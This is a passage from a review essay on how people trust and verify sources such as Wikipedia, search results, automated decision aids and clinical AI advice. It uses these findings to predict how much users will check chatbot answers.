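Errors did not significantly change the novices' trust, but the experts' trust fell by about 18 percentage points between the original and the worst version. The reasons people gave fit the model. Of the experts who explained their answer, 38% referred to the content or their own knowledge of it, compared with 7% of the novices. Nearly half the novices cited surface features such as the writing or the references, and a third cited Wikipedia's reputation.

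The University of Twente's *Blind faith in Wikipedia*, a press summary of the experiment, reports Lucassen's view that people skim articles and usually believe them blindly. "Blindly" fits the novices in that their trust was unrelated to an article's accuracy. But three in ten of them distrusted an article with no errors, so their inability to tell good articles from bad was as much a problem as their excess of trust. Some acknowledged this, saying they couldn't vouch for terms they didn't understand.

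The experts' result is more worrying, though it has milder explanations than blind faith. Someone who likes cars may not know how a turbocharger works. The instructions said only that participants would give their opinion of an article, so nobody was looking for mistakes, and finding them had no consequences for participants. A yes-or-no question about a whole article is also a crude measure, because someone who noticed one error among a dozen correct statements might still have answered yes. The experiment did not test whether participants believed the false statements afterwards.

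References can reassure readers who don't examine them. Lucassen and colleagues gave 23 students four Wikipedia articles, two of which had reference lists from unrelated articles. The article on comets, for instance, cited sources about the Pope, and the one on infrared cited sources about triceratops. Afterwards 17 students said they had taken the references into account, but only six had noticed that half the lists were irrelevant. Lucassen calls this "reference blindness".

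Students nevertheless trusted the articles with irrelevant references less, rating them 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 for the articles with proper references. Lucassen attributes the drop mainly to students who already had little trust in Wikipedia and therefore read more carefully. The evidence for that is weak, because the effect only narrowly missed significance among the more trusting students and the two groups may not differ. Every student also saw the two articles with proper references first, so boredom or growing suspicion could have lowered the later ratings. The count of six in 23 comes from a small sample, but it is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on these comparisons.

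### How often readers open a reference

Outside the laboratory, very few readers open the sources. Piccardi and colleagues recorded how people used references on the English Wikipedia for four weeks in autumn 2018 and another four in spring 2019, excluding logged-in users and anyone who had edited an article. In the second period, readers clicked on at least one reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Of the 24 million different web addresses cited across the encyclopedia, 93% received no clicks.

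Desktop readers can also see a source's details, such as its title and publisher, by holding the cursor over a footnote number. They did so for more than a second in 1.4% of page views. Readers rarely clicked on the number itself, but a third of desktop readers' clicks on it led directly to a click on the source.

Readers clicked on references more often in short and low-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues matched articles on topic, popularity and number of references, and found a click rate of 0.68% for short articles and 0.27% for long ones. Lower-quality articles also drew more clicks than better ones of similar length. People who read short, obscure articles may be unusually keen on sources, so the researchers also followed 120,000 articles that had grown between the two periods without changing much in popularity. An article tended to get fewer clicks after it grew, and the difference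 was statistically significant for articles that had grown by 17% or more.

Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people open references mainly when the article hasn't told them what they wanted to know. The kinds of references that attract clicks favour this explanation over doubt, although a thin article could also make readers more suspicious. Words such as "obituary", "wife" and "daughter" predicted a click, while references about awards and career moves got fewer. Readers who click on an obituary are more likely to want the rest of the story than to doubt that the person died. If so, readers open a reference to test a claim in well below 0.29% of page views.

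*Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a more recent review of how people read Wikipedia, takes its figures on reference clicks from the same 2019 records. It also reports that the encyclopedia then had over 35 million reference links, which received more than 14 million clicks in a month. These figures cover only the English edition and predate the wide use of chatbots.

A page view without a click on a citation does not show that the reader believed the article. The reader may have doubted it and gone to a search engine, which click records would not capture. A reader who holds the cursor over a footnote and sees that the source is a BBC report has also done a modest check without clicking. Clicks on a chatbot's citations are just as hard to interpret.

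The records do show that readers don't routinely use the references to verify what they read. At the average rate, someone who viewed 1,000 articles in a year would open a reference in about three of those views. References may still protect readers who never open them, because any reader who does could correct a mistake for everybody else. At the same rate, an article with 100,000 views a month would have about 290 in which someone opened a source. This works less well for obscure articles, whose readers click more often but may number only a handful a month.

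### Using a source and distrusting it

Many people use Wikipedia despite doubts about it. One contributor whom Kittur and colleagues surveyed called it "impossible to trust completely". In an experiment reported in *So you know you're getting the best possible information* (Pirolli, Wollny and Suh, 2009), participants who said they used Wikipedia more tended to rate its articles and authors as less credible. This is surprising, because Patton's review of automation found a weak positive link between trust and use. Perhaps frequent users have seen more bad articles, or know more about how people write Wikipedia. They may also have learned which articles they can safely use, so they could have low trust in Wikipedia overall and still rely sensibly on parts of it.

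Not all users distrust Wikipedia, however. In a later experiment by Lucassen with 72 students, 62% used Wikipedia at least weekly and only one never used it. They gave eight unpolished articles an average trust rating of 5.1 out of 7. In the car engine experiment, participants cited Wikipedia itself about equally often as a reason to trust the article and as a reason to distrust it.

Many universities warn students against citing Wikipedia in assignments, as Zastrow (2017) reported in a news article for Nature. Such rules are mostly about what counts as a source in academic work, so a lecturer can enforce them and still look things up on Wikipedia every day. But the warnings have added to the impression of a gap between people's attitudes toward Wikipedia and their use of it.

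In a randomised trial reported in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) found that putting ideas into Wikipedia led scientists to use them more in their published papers. They commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and kept the rest as a control group. They also found a correlation between Wikipedia content and later papers across thousands of existing articles, but this could arise because a topic that is becoming popular attracts both editors and researchers. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the trial's result.

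The trial shows that Wikipedia articles influenced what scientists wrote, but not that the scientists deferred to them, since it doesn't establish how many checked the information first. A chemist might find a topic through Wikipedia, then follow the references and read the original papers before using any of it. Researchers use review papers in much this way, and Thompson compares these articles to reviews that anyone can read and that editors constantly update.

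### Displays of edit history and reliability

Since readers rarely look at an article's history, several researchers have tried summarizing it on the page. Kittur and colleagues designed a panel showing how much of the text came from anonymous users, who had made the last edit, and how much the article had changed over the past day, month and year. One version suggested a stable article by established editors, and another suggested the opposite. Online workers read an average of about three articles each from a set of eight, with one of the panels on each article, and rated how strongly they felt each article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. The text of each article was the same whichever panel appeared with it.

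Compared with no panel, the favourable panel raised articles' ratings and the unfavourable one lowered them. The effect was about the same size for good and poor articles, and for controversial and uncontroversial subjects. The panel accounted for roughly three times as much of the variation in ratings as the article's quality did. But the workers first had to answer questions about the panel, including how trustworthy they considered the last editor, so they could not overlook it as an ordinary reader might. Pirolli and colleagues tested WikiDashboard, a working tool that shows the editing history of an article and its authors, and found that using it raised ratings of both.

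Kittur and colleagues' experiment shows that people adjust their trust in an article when they see a summary of its history, and they presumably would do the same if the summary were wrong. Because the panels did not reflect the articles' real histories, the experiment can't show that such displays help readers make better-informed judgements, as Kittur and colleagues hope they will.

Lucassen's experiment with 72 students makes the same problem clearer. Each student judged eight articles of the same official quality grade. Six carried fictitious star ratings for credibility, half of them high and half low. Lucassen told the students that the stars came from one of three systems: votes by about 90 earlier visitors; a simple formula that counted words, references and pictures; or a nonexistent "adaptive neural network" that supposedly used author characteristics and the edit history. The table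 gives average ratings out of 7.

| Supposed origin of the stars | Trust in the article, high rating | Trust in the article, low rating | Trust in the rating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stars shown | 5.1 | 5.1 | – |
| Visitors' votes | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Simple formula | 5.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Neural network | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Only the neural network shifted trust significantly in both directions. The students knew almost nothing about how it worked, and many came up with their own ideas about it. One took "characteristics of the authors" to mean what they had written before, and another took it to mean how long they had been active. Lucassen suggests that people tend to expect good things of a system they know little about, and that these students approved of a method they had partly made up themselves.

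The students judged the formula much more harshly, even though it used features that similar students had relied on in the think-aloud study. Once they saw the rules written down, they sensibly objected that a short article isn't necessarily inaccurate and that a long list of references may be a bad one. Lucassen recommends preventing misplaced trust in complex systems by explaining how they work or warning people where they are likely to fail. But an explanation may also put people off using a system if they disagree with its method, as many of the students did with the formula.

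## Experiments with automated decision aids

An automated decision aid monitors a system or examines a case, then reports what it has found or recommends what to do. Examples include cockpit warning systems and programs that read a heart trace and suggest a diagnosis. Like a chatbot, such an aid usually gives one recommendation instead of a page of alternatives. Experimenters can control how often the aid is wrong and have people use it for dozens of decisions, so these studies show how people treat a source they are used to.

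Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a chatbot might suggest a dose of ibuprofen to someone who takes blood pressure tablets. If it doesn't mention the risk of combining them and the user overlooks it too, the user makes an omission error. If it wrongly states that the two are safe together and the user takes both on that advice, the user makes a commission error.

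### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each of 80 students flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marked point on a map.

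Half the students had an aid that announced events and said what to do, but it missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the screen. Of the 39 students in the analysis, one never followed a wrong instruction and nine followed all six.

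Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The 1999 paper's abstract says students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true for the events where the aid failed, but not for all 100 events. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
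| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka doesn't report the figure of 6.0, which comes from subtracting the other two averages from the total. On these numbers, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled correctly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. It would therefore have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five. This estimate assumes that students would have treated a worse aid in the same way, which is doubtful, and that every error matters equally, which is untrue in a real cockpit. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reviews this research and cites a similar threshold of about 70% reliability, below which people perform worse or stop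 using the aid.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not follow it because of an inflated view of its reliability. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. All the students were undergraduates earning course credit, who had a joystick to attend to and nothing at stake.

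### Why people stop monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both errors mainly in terms of attention. They find that complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, because people shift their attention from whatever the machine seems to be handling to the tasks they must do by hand. People whose only job is to watch the automation tend to catch its failures.

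People have little reason to check a reliable aid, especially if its reliability never changes. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop in which someone who accepts a recommendation without checking, and sees nothing bad happen, is less likely to check the next one. This can happen even when the recommendation was wrong, because the error may have no visible consequences.

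*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. Low accountability should have a similar effect, because people who won't have to answer for missing a failure have less reason to look for it.

Some inattention to automated aids is sensible. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that even someone who checked a reliable system at the ideal rate would miss an occasional failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Fok and Weld make much the same point when they distinguish grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy. To show that people monitor too little, a researcher has to record how often they look and compare that with how often they should.

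Parasuraman and Manzey find both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Expertise helps people recognise a bad recommendation once they examine the evidence, but it doesn't make them examine it, and experts may have seen the aid be right for years. Goddard cites a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues that found an omission rate of 55%. In the studies Goddard reviewed, more experienced physicians were often better at spotting wrong advice, but one study found that experience with a particular aid made people monitor it less well.

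People can check the evidence and still miss an automated aid's errors. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who called up readings that contradicted an aid but followed it anyway, apparently without taking in what they had seen. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report something similar among professional pilots. When describing their decisions after flying a simulator, the pilots tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there.

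### Wrong advice from clinical software

Goddard searched for studies of automation bias in medicine, aviation and other fields, and 74 met the criteria for the review. Only four were similar enough to combine into one estimate. In three of them, clinicians read heart traces with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Wrong computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

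Clinicians made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer's output and in 172 of 407 cases (42%) without it. The software therefore accounted for about 12 percentage points of the 54% error rate, and the rest of the errors would probably have happened anyway.

Four other studies in the review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Goddard considers such switches the clearest measure of automation bias, but these studies had no control group. The 11% figure came from physicians looking up answers in electronic resources they had chosen themselves, which is more like using a search engine than obeying an alarm.

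In the studies for which Goddard reports both gains and losses, the gains were larger. In one, consulting the decision aid added a missing correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and removed a correct one in 6%. In another, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases. A hospital could reasonably keep either system if the new errors were no more dangerous than the ones it prevented.

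### What reduced the errors

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second was told they must. A third group was told to check and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

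None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. The lessons about automation bias did reduce commission errors, but students who had them still followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for students told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. The difference between "could" and "must" was not statistically significant. Neither a partner nor the on-screen word made a significant difference.

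Omission errors are probably harder to prevent because nothing prompts the person to check. A student could avoid a commission error by glancing at the one gauge named in the aid's message, but avoiding an omission error meant watching every gauge all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. Designers of AI systems have since tried stronger measures than a word on the screen, such as enforced pauses.

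Holding people accountable for their accuracy has had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help, but showing separate ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of one overall score did.

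These results are compatible if accountability works by changing what people attend to. A student who expects to justify each decision has a new reason to check the gauges. A professional pilot probably already feels responsible for the aircraft, so accountability may add little. A sentence telling recruiters that the decision is theirs may be no more effective than the word "Verify".

Seeing an aid fail seems to make people check its advice more than being told that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen mistakes later checked more of the relevant data before accepting a diagnosis. Commission errors were associated with less checking, but the study was too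 small to show how many errors the training would prevent. The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, since a few early failures interrupt the run of successes from which people learn not to check.

### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Some experiments have found the opposite problem, with people rejecting an algorithm that is better than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business school applicants would do. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster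 than in a human who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, participants estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph moved an average of 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own. Professional national security forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

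The biggest difference between these experiments is whether people saw the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each forecast, which made the algorithm's mistakes obvious. Logg and colleagues gave no such feedback, so their participants had to rely on their general expectations of algorithms. Those expectations are often favourable; Goddard cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people began with a more positive view of an automated aid than of a human one.

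This also helps explain why Skitka's students kept following a faulty aid. They knew it could make mistakes, but they could catch one only by checking the gauges, which they often failed to do. Rejecting the aid would also have left them with more work, whereas Dietvorst's participants could reject the model with no extra effort. The same person could plausibly rely on a system until an error becomes obvious, then avoid it even where it performs better than they do. In a 2018 paper, however, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

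### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Doctors get advice from AI systems that read images or discuss a case in ordinary language, and researchers have planted errors in that advice to see which doctors notice them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

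| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised accuracy in the first column. To measure the harm alone, researchers need to know how accurate people are without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

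A more accurate system does less damage overall. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all readings, to automation bias.

The clearest test with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, alongside their usual resources. Half were given the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half were given recommendations into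 which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

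These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the flawed-advice group's first choice was right in between 54% and 62% of the cases with planted errors, depending on whether the raw or adjusted difference is used. That is still a majority, but about 30 to 35 percentage points lower than with sound advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

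Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations mislead even physicians with AI training. The trial supports that, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course made physicians less vulnerable. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a much shorter lesson, a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, before they worked with a chatbot. The students still did not reliably tell when the chatbot was helping them and when it was misleading them.

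## What the older findings predict for chatbots, and why they might not carry over

If people treat chatbots as they have treated search engines, Wikipedia and automated decision aids, six things should happen.

1. Few users will open the sources. Readers of the English Wikipedia clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, and mostly seem to have wanted more information, not proof. If chatbot users opened a source for even one answer in 20, the comparison with Wikipedia would be misleading.
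2. Users will usually take the first answer. Searchers favoured the top links even when experimenters had moved worse results there, and an answer box reduced clicks on the links below it.
3. A wrong answer will leave users worse off than no tool. Students who saw mostly wrong search results made more mistakes about medical treatments than students who saw none.
4. Trust will follow the system's reputation more than the quality of the particular answer. Planted errors in articles about car engines did not significantly change novices' trust, and a third of the novices who gave reasons cited Wikipedia's reputation.
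5. Signs of sourcing, such as footnote numbers or the phrase "according to research", will raise trust whether or not the sources are sound. Only six of 23 students noticed that half the Wikipedia articles they read had irrelevant references.
6. Checking will fall as accuracy rises. People who used a consistently reliable automated system stopped watching it closely, and those who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less.

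The first and last predictions are about checking, the second and third are about what people adopt, and the other two are about stated trust, so some could be true without the others. The third applies only to questions the chatbot gets wrong. Skitka's students did better overall with their fallible aid than without it, and chatbot users may also do better on average. The fifth has the weakest support, because the Wikipedia readers did rate the articles with irrelevant references lower.

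### When checking is worth the effort

The sixth prediction does not require people to be lazy. A simple rule is to check an answer when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d is the chance that a check corrects it, and c is the effort of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

The numbers below are hypothetical. A wrong answer costs the user $5, a check corrects 80% of errors, and each check takes about a minute, which costs $0.33 at $20 an hour.

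| | p = 0.10 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss a check prevents | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Cost of a check | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No |
| Errors that survive, per 100 answers | 2 | 5 |
| Checking costs plus losses, per 100 answers | $43 | $25 |

The more accurate source leaves the user with more errors, because checking is no longer worthwhile once the source's error rate, p, falls below 8.25%. An unchecked source would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time to leave fewer errors than a source that is wrong 10% of the time but always checked. The user is still $18 better off with the more accurate source.

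Skipping the check may be less sensible when other people share the loss. If half of the $5 loss falls on someone else, then even at p = 0.10 a check saves the user an average of only $0.20, less than the $0.33 it costs. A self-interested user would skip it, even though it would save the two people a combined $0.40.

More errors go uncaught in this example because the user checks either everything or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) instead lets a worker decide how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. Like *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the paper assumes that each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. The worker stops when the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute. With a worse draft, the worker checks for longer but stops at the same level of risk.

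In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it, and 600 to deal with one that the worker misses. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, whether the AI gets 30% of them wrong or 2%. A tenfold improvement in the AI saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't make the finished work any more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking takes more time than it saves. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. These versions differ on whether more errors survive, but in all of them people check less as accuracy rises, so the sixth prediction doesn't depend on which one is right.

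Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings, and its instructions stated the costs. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it switched abruptly between checking everything and checking nothing, near the point where the costs broke even. This is closer to the simple rule than to Lijo's gradual one. When Lijo gave it one-tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

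### What users know about the error rate

The rule assumes that users know p for the kind of question they are asking, but in practice they have to guess. Someone who believes p is 0.05 when it is really 0.10 skips the checks, keeps all ten errors and loses $50 per 100 answers instead of $43. Someone who believes p is 0.10 when it is really 0.05 checks every answer and loses $38 instead of $25, which is the worse mistake in this example. But excessive suspicion can never waste more than the $33 spent on checking, while losses from excessive trust grow with the error rate. If half the answers were wrong, a user who never checked would lose $250, compared with $83 for one who always did. Lijo finds a similar asymmetry in time. A user who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses up to 33.5 minutes a task, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses about seven.

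Few people will gather enough evidence to estimate p well. To be 95% confident that it is below 8.25%, a user would need about 35 checked answers in a row without an error, even if the checks caught every error. The error rate also differs between chatbots and subjects. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites an audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. That range includes the break-even point in the example, but acting on an unsafe medical answer could cost far more than $5, so checking would probably be worthwhile even at the low end.

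Experience with a chatbot can teach users how reliable it is, but it can also mislead them. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models perceived reliability as starting from a stated error rate, falling when people encounter errors and rising when answers prove right. In that model, people find out each time whether the answer was right. Chatbot users often don't, so the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe could lead them to check less even if the chatbot had not improved.

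*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so as a chatbot's errors become less common, people may also catch a smaller share of them when they check (a lower d). If d in the example fell from 0.8 to 0.5, checking would be worthwhile only at error rates above about 13%, instead of 8%.

Employers who pay people to review AI output face a related problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. A reviewer who does nothing still hands in mostly correct work, so the employer has less and less improvement to reward.

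### How people screen what others tell them

People usually decide whether to believe an answer about ibuprofen without multiplying probabilities. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans evolved quicker ways to guard against misinformation from other people. People judge a source by whether it is competent and well-meaning, and the content by whether it fits what they already believe. Matching trust to each topic and situation takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the source. If they do the same with chatbots, the fourth prediction should hold.

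Sperber and colleagues compare people's vigilance about what they are told to walking through a crowd. People barely notice that they are watching others' movements until someone seems about to bump into them. On this account, a chatbot user is always slightly on guard and checks more carefully when something seems wrong. But someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may not notice a wrong one, since they have few beliefs that it could contradict.

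Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. In experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement at first and needed effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, experiments that use trivia questions will overestimate deference to chatbots, because people are more alert when they need the answer.

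Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), objects that people can watch for deception without detecting it. Research on lie detection has found only a few weak cues to lying. Michaelian concludes that what people tell each other is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. On this view, deliberate scrutiny works well, but people seldom bother with it because it takes a lot of effort.

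The objection concerns dishonesty, but a chatbot's ordinary mistakes look more like incompetence. Michaelian doesn't settle whether vigilance helps against incompetence, but suspects that it contributes little there too. If so, the number of false beliefs people pick up from chatbots will depend mostly on the chatbots' accuracy and only slightly on the users' judgement. The findings on Wikipedia's novice readers also suggest this.

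Kubsch applies epistemic vigilance to AI by distinguishing between people's general suspicion and their ability to tell sound answers from unsound ones, which depends on what they know. Fluent, confident prose lowers suspicion whether the answer is right or wrong. Kubsch argues that people automatically notice when an answer contradicts their own knowledge, but differ in whether they act on the contradiction when the answer sounds confident. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this tendency to act in people facing a confidently wrong AI. Until someone does, the theory is too easy to fit to any result, since a researcher can label users vigilant or not according to whether they checked the answer.

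### The machine heuristic

People may also trust chatbots because chatbots are machines. In *The MAIN Model* (2008), Sundar proposed that features of a technology prompt people to judge credibility online by simple rules, or heuristics. One of these is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine's choices are objective and free of ideological bias. In an experiment, Sundar and Nass gave participants identical news stories but told them different things about who had selected the stories. Participants rated the stories' quality higher when told that a computer had chosen them than when told that news editors had. But they liked the stories best when told that other users had chosen them.

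Sundar expected a humanlike interface to weaken the heuristic. That limits how far it can explain trust in chatbots, which talk much as people do. The stereotype of machines is also mixed. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure it, found that people associate machines with "rigid" and "superfluous" as well as "expert" and "fair". Someone who thinks machines are fair but rigid might accept a chatbot's account of tax law but reject its advice about a friend.

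The communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee raises a theoretical objection in Lee and Lin's interview *Minding the source* (2025). Heuristics should influence people most when they are thinking least, but an older line of research holds that this is when people treat a computer much like a person. To resolve this, Lee suggests that people apply the machine heuristic only when something unexpected makes them think about the source. If so, users would give little thought to the chatbot being a machine until it said something odd. Lee says this idea still needs testing.

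In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, from a profile labelled as a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no significant difference overall. People who endorsed the machine heuristic gave higher ratings for credibility and accuracy, but the label mattered only to those who endorsed it most strongly, and only in an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. The questionnaire about the heuristic may partly measure a general readiness to believe. Each participant also saw only one tweet, whereas someone who has used a chatbot for months could rely much more on that experience than on a stereotype about machines.

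### Differences that could break the analogy

Some users see little difference between chatbots and search engines. *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024) reports that young people in India and the United States applied their rules of thumb for search engines and social media to chatbots. Many thought a single AI answer was as credible as search results, and quicker to get. But the tools differ in at least six ways, and most of these differences could make people either more or less deferential than the older studies suggest.

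The most obvious difference is that a chatbot shows no rival results. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that searchers who dislike one result can choose another, but chatbot users can't. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, add that merging several sources into one narrative can hide uncertainty and disagreement among them. Users would then have less reason to suspect an error than anyone in the search experiments. But rival results can also be worse than the first one. When Aslett and colleagues asked people to check false news stories, many found unreliable sites, which a chatbot that chose its sources well could have avoided.

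A chatbot also gives every answer in the same fluent voice. Web pages and Wikipedia articles vary in polish, and readers who don't know a subject use polish to judge accuracy. This is a rough guide, but a hasty, badly written page probably does contain more mistakes. When a chatbot writes its wrong answers as well as its right ones, users can't tell them apart by the writing. Users who still take good writing as a sign of accuracy will trust nearly everything it says, and those who stop will have little to judge by except the chatbot's reputation.

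Answers tailored to the question are harder to check. Sadeddine and colleagues give the example of someone who enters their cholesterol results. A search engine returns general pages about cholesterol, while a chatbot can offer an initial diagnosis and recommendations. No web page discusses that exact case, so the user has to work out whether the general information supports the specific advice, which raises c. But people know their own circumstances, so they may notice when an answer assumes something untrue about them.

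Chatbot answers have no stable page or editors, so one person's checking is less useful to others. A correction on Wikipedia reaches every later reader, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and a user who catches an error usually protects only themselves. The same low rate of checking could therefore do more harm with chatbots than with Wikipedia. However, users who realise that no editor has read their answer might reasonably check more often.

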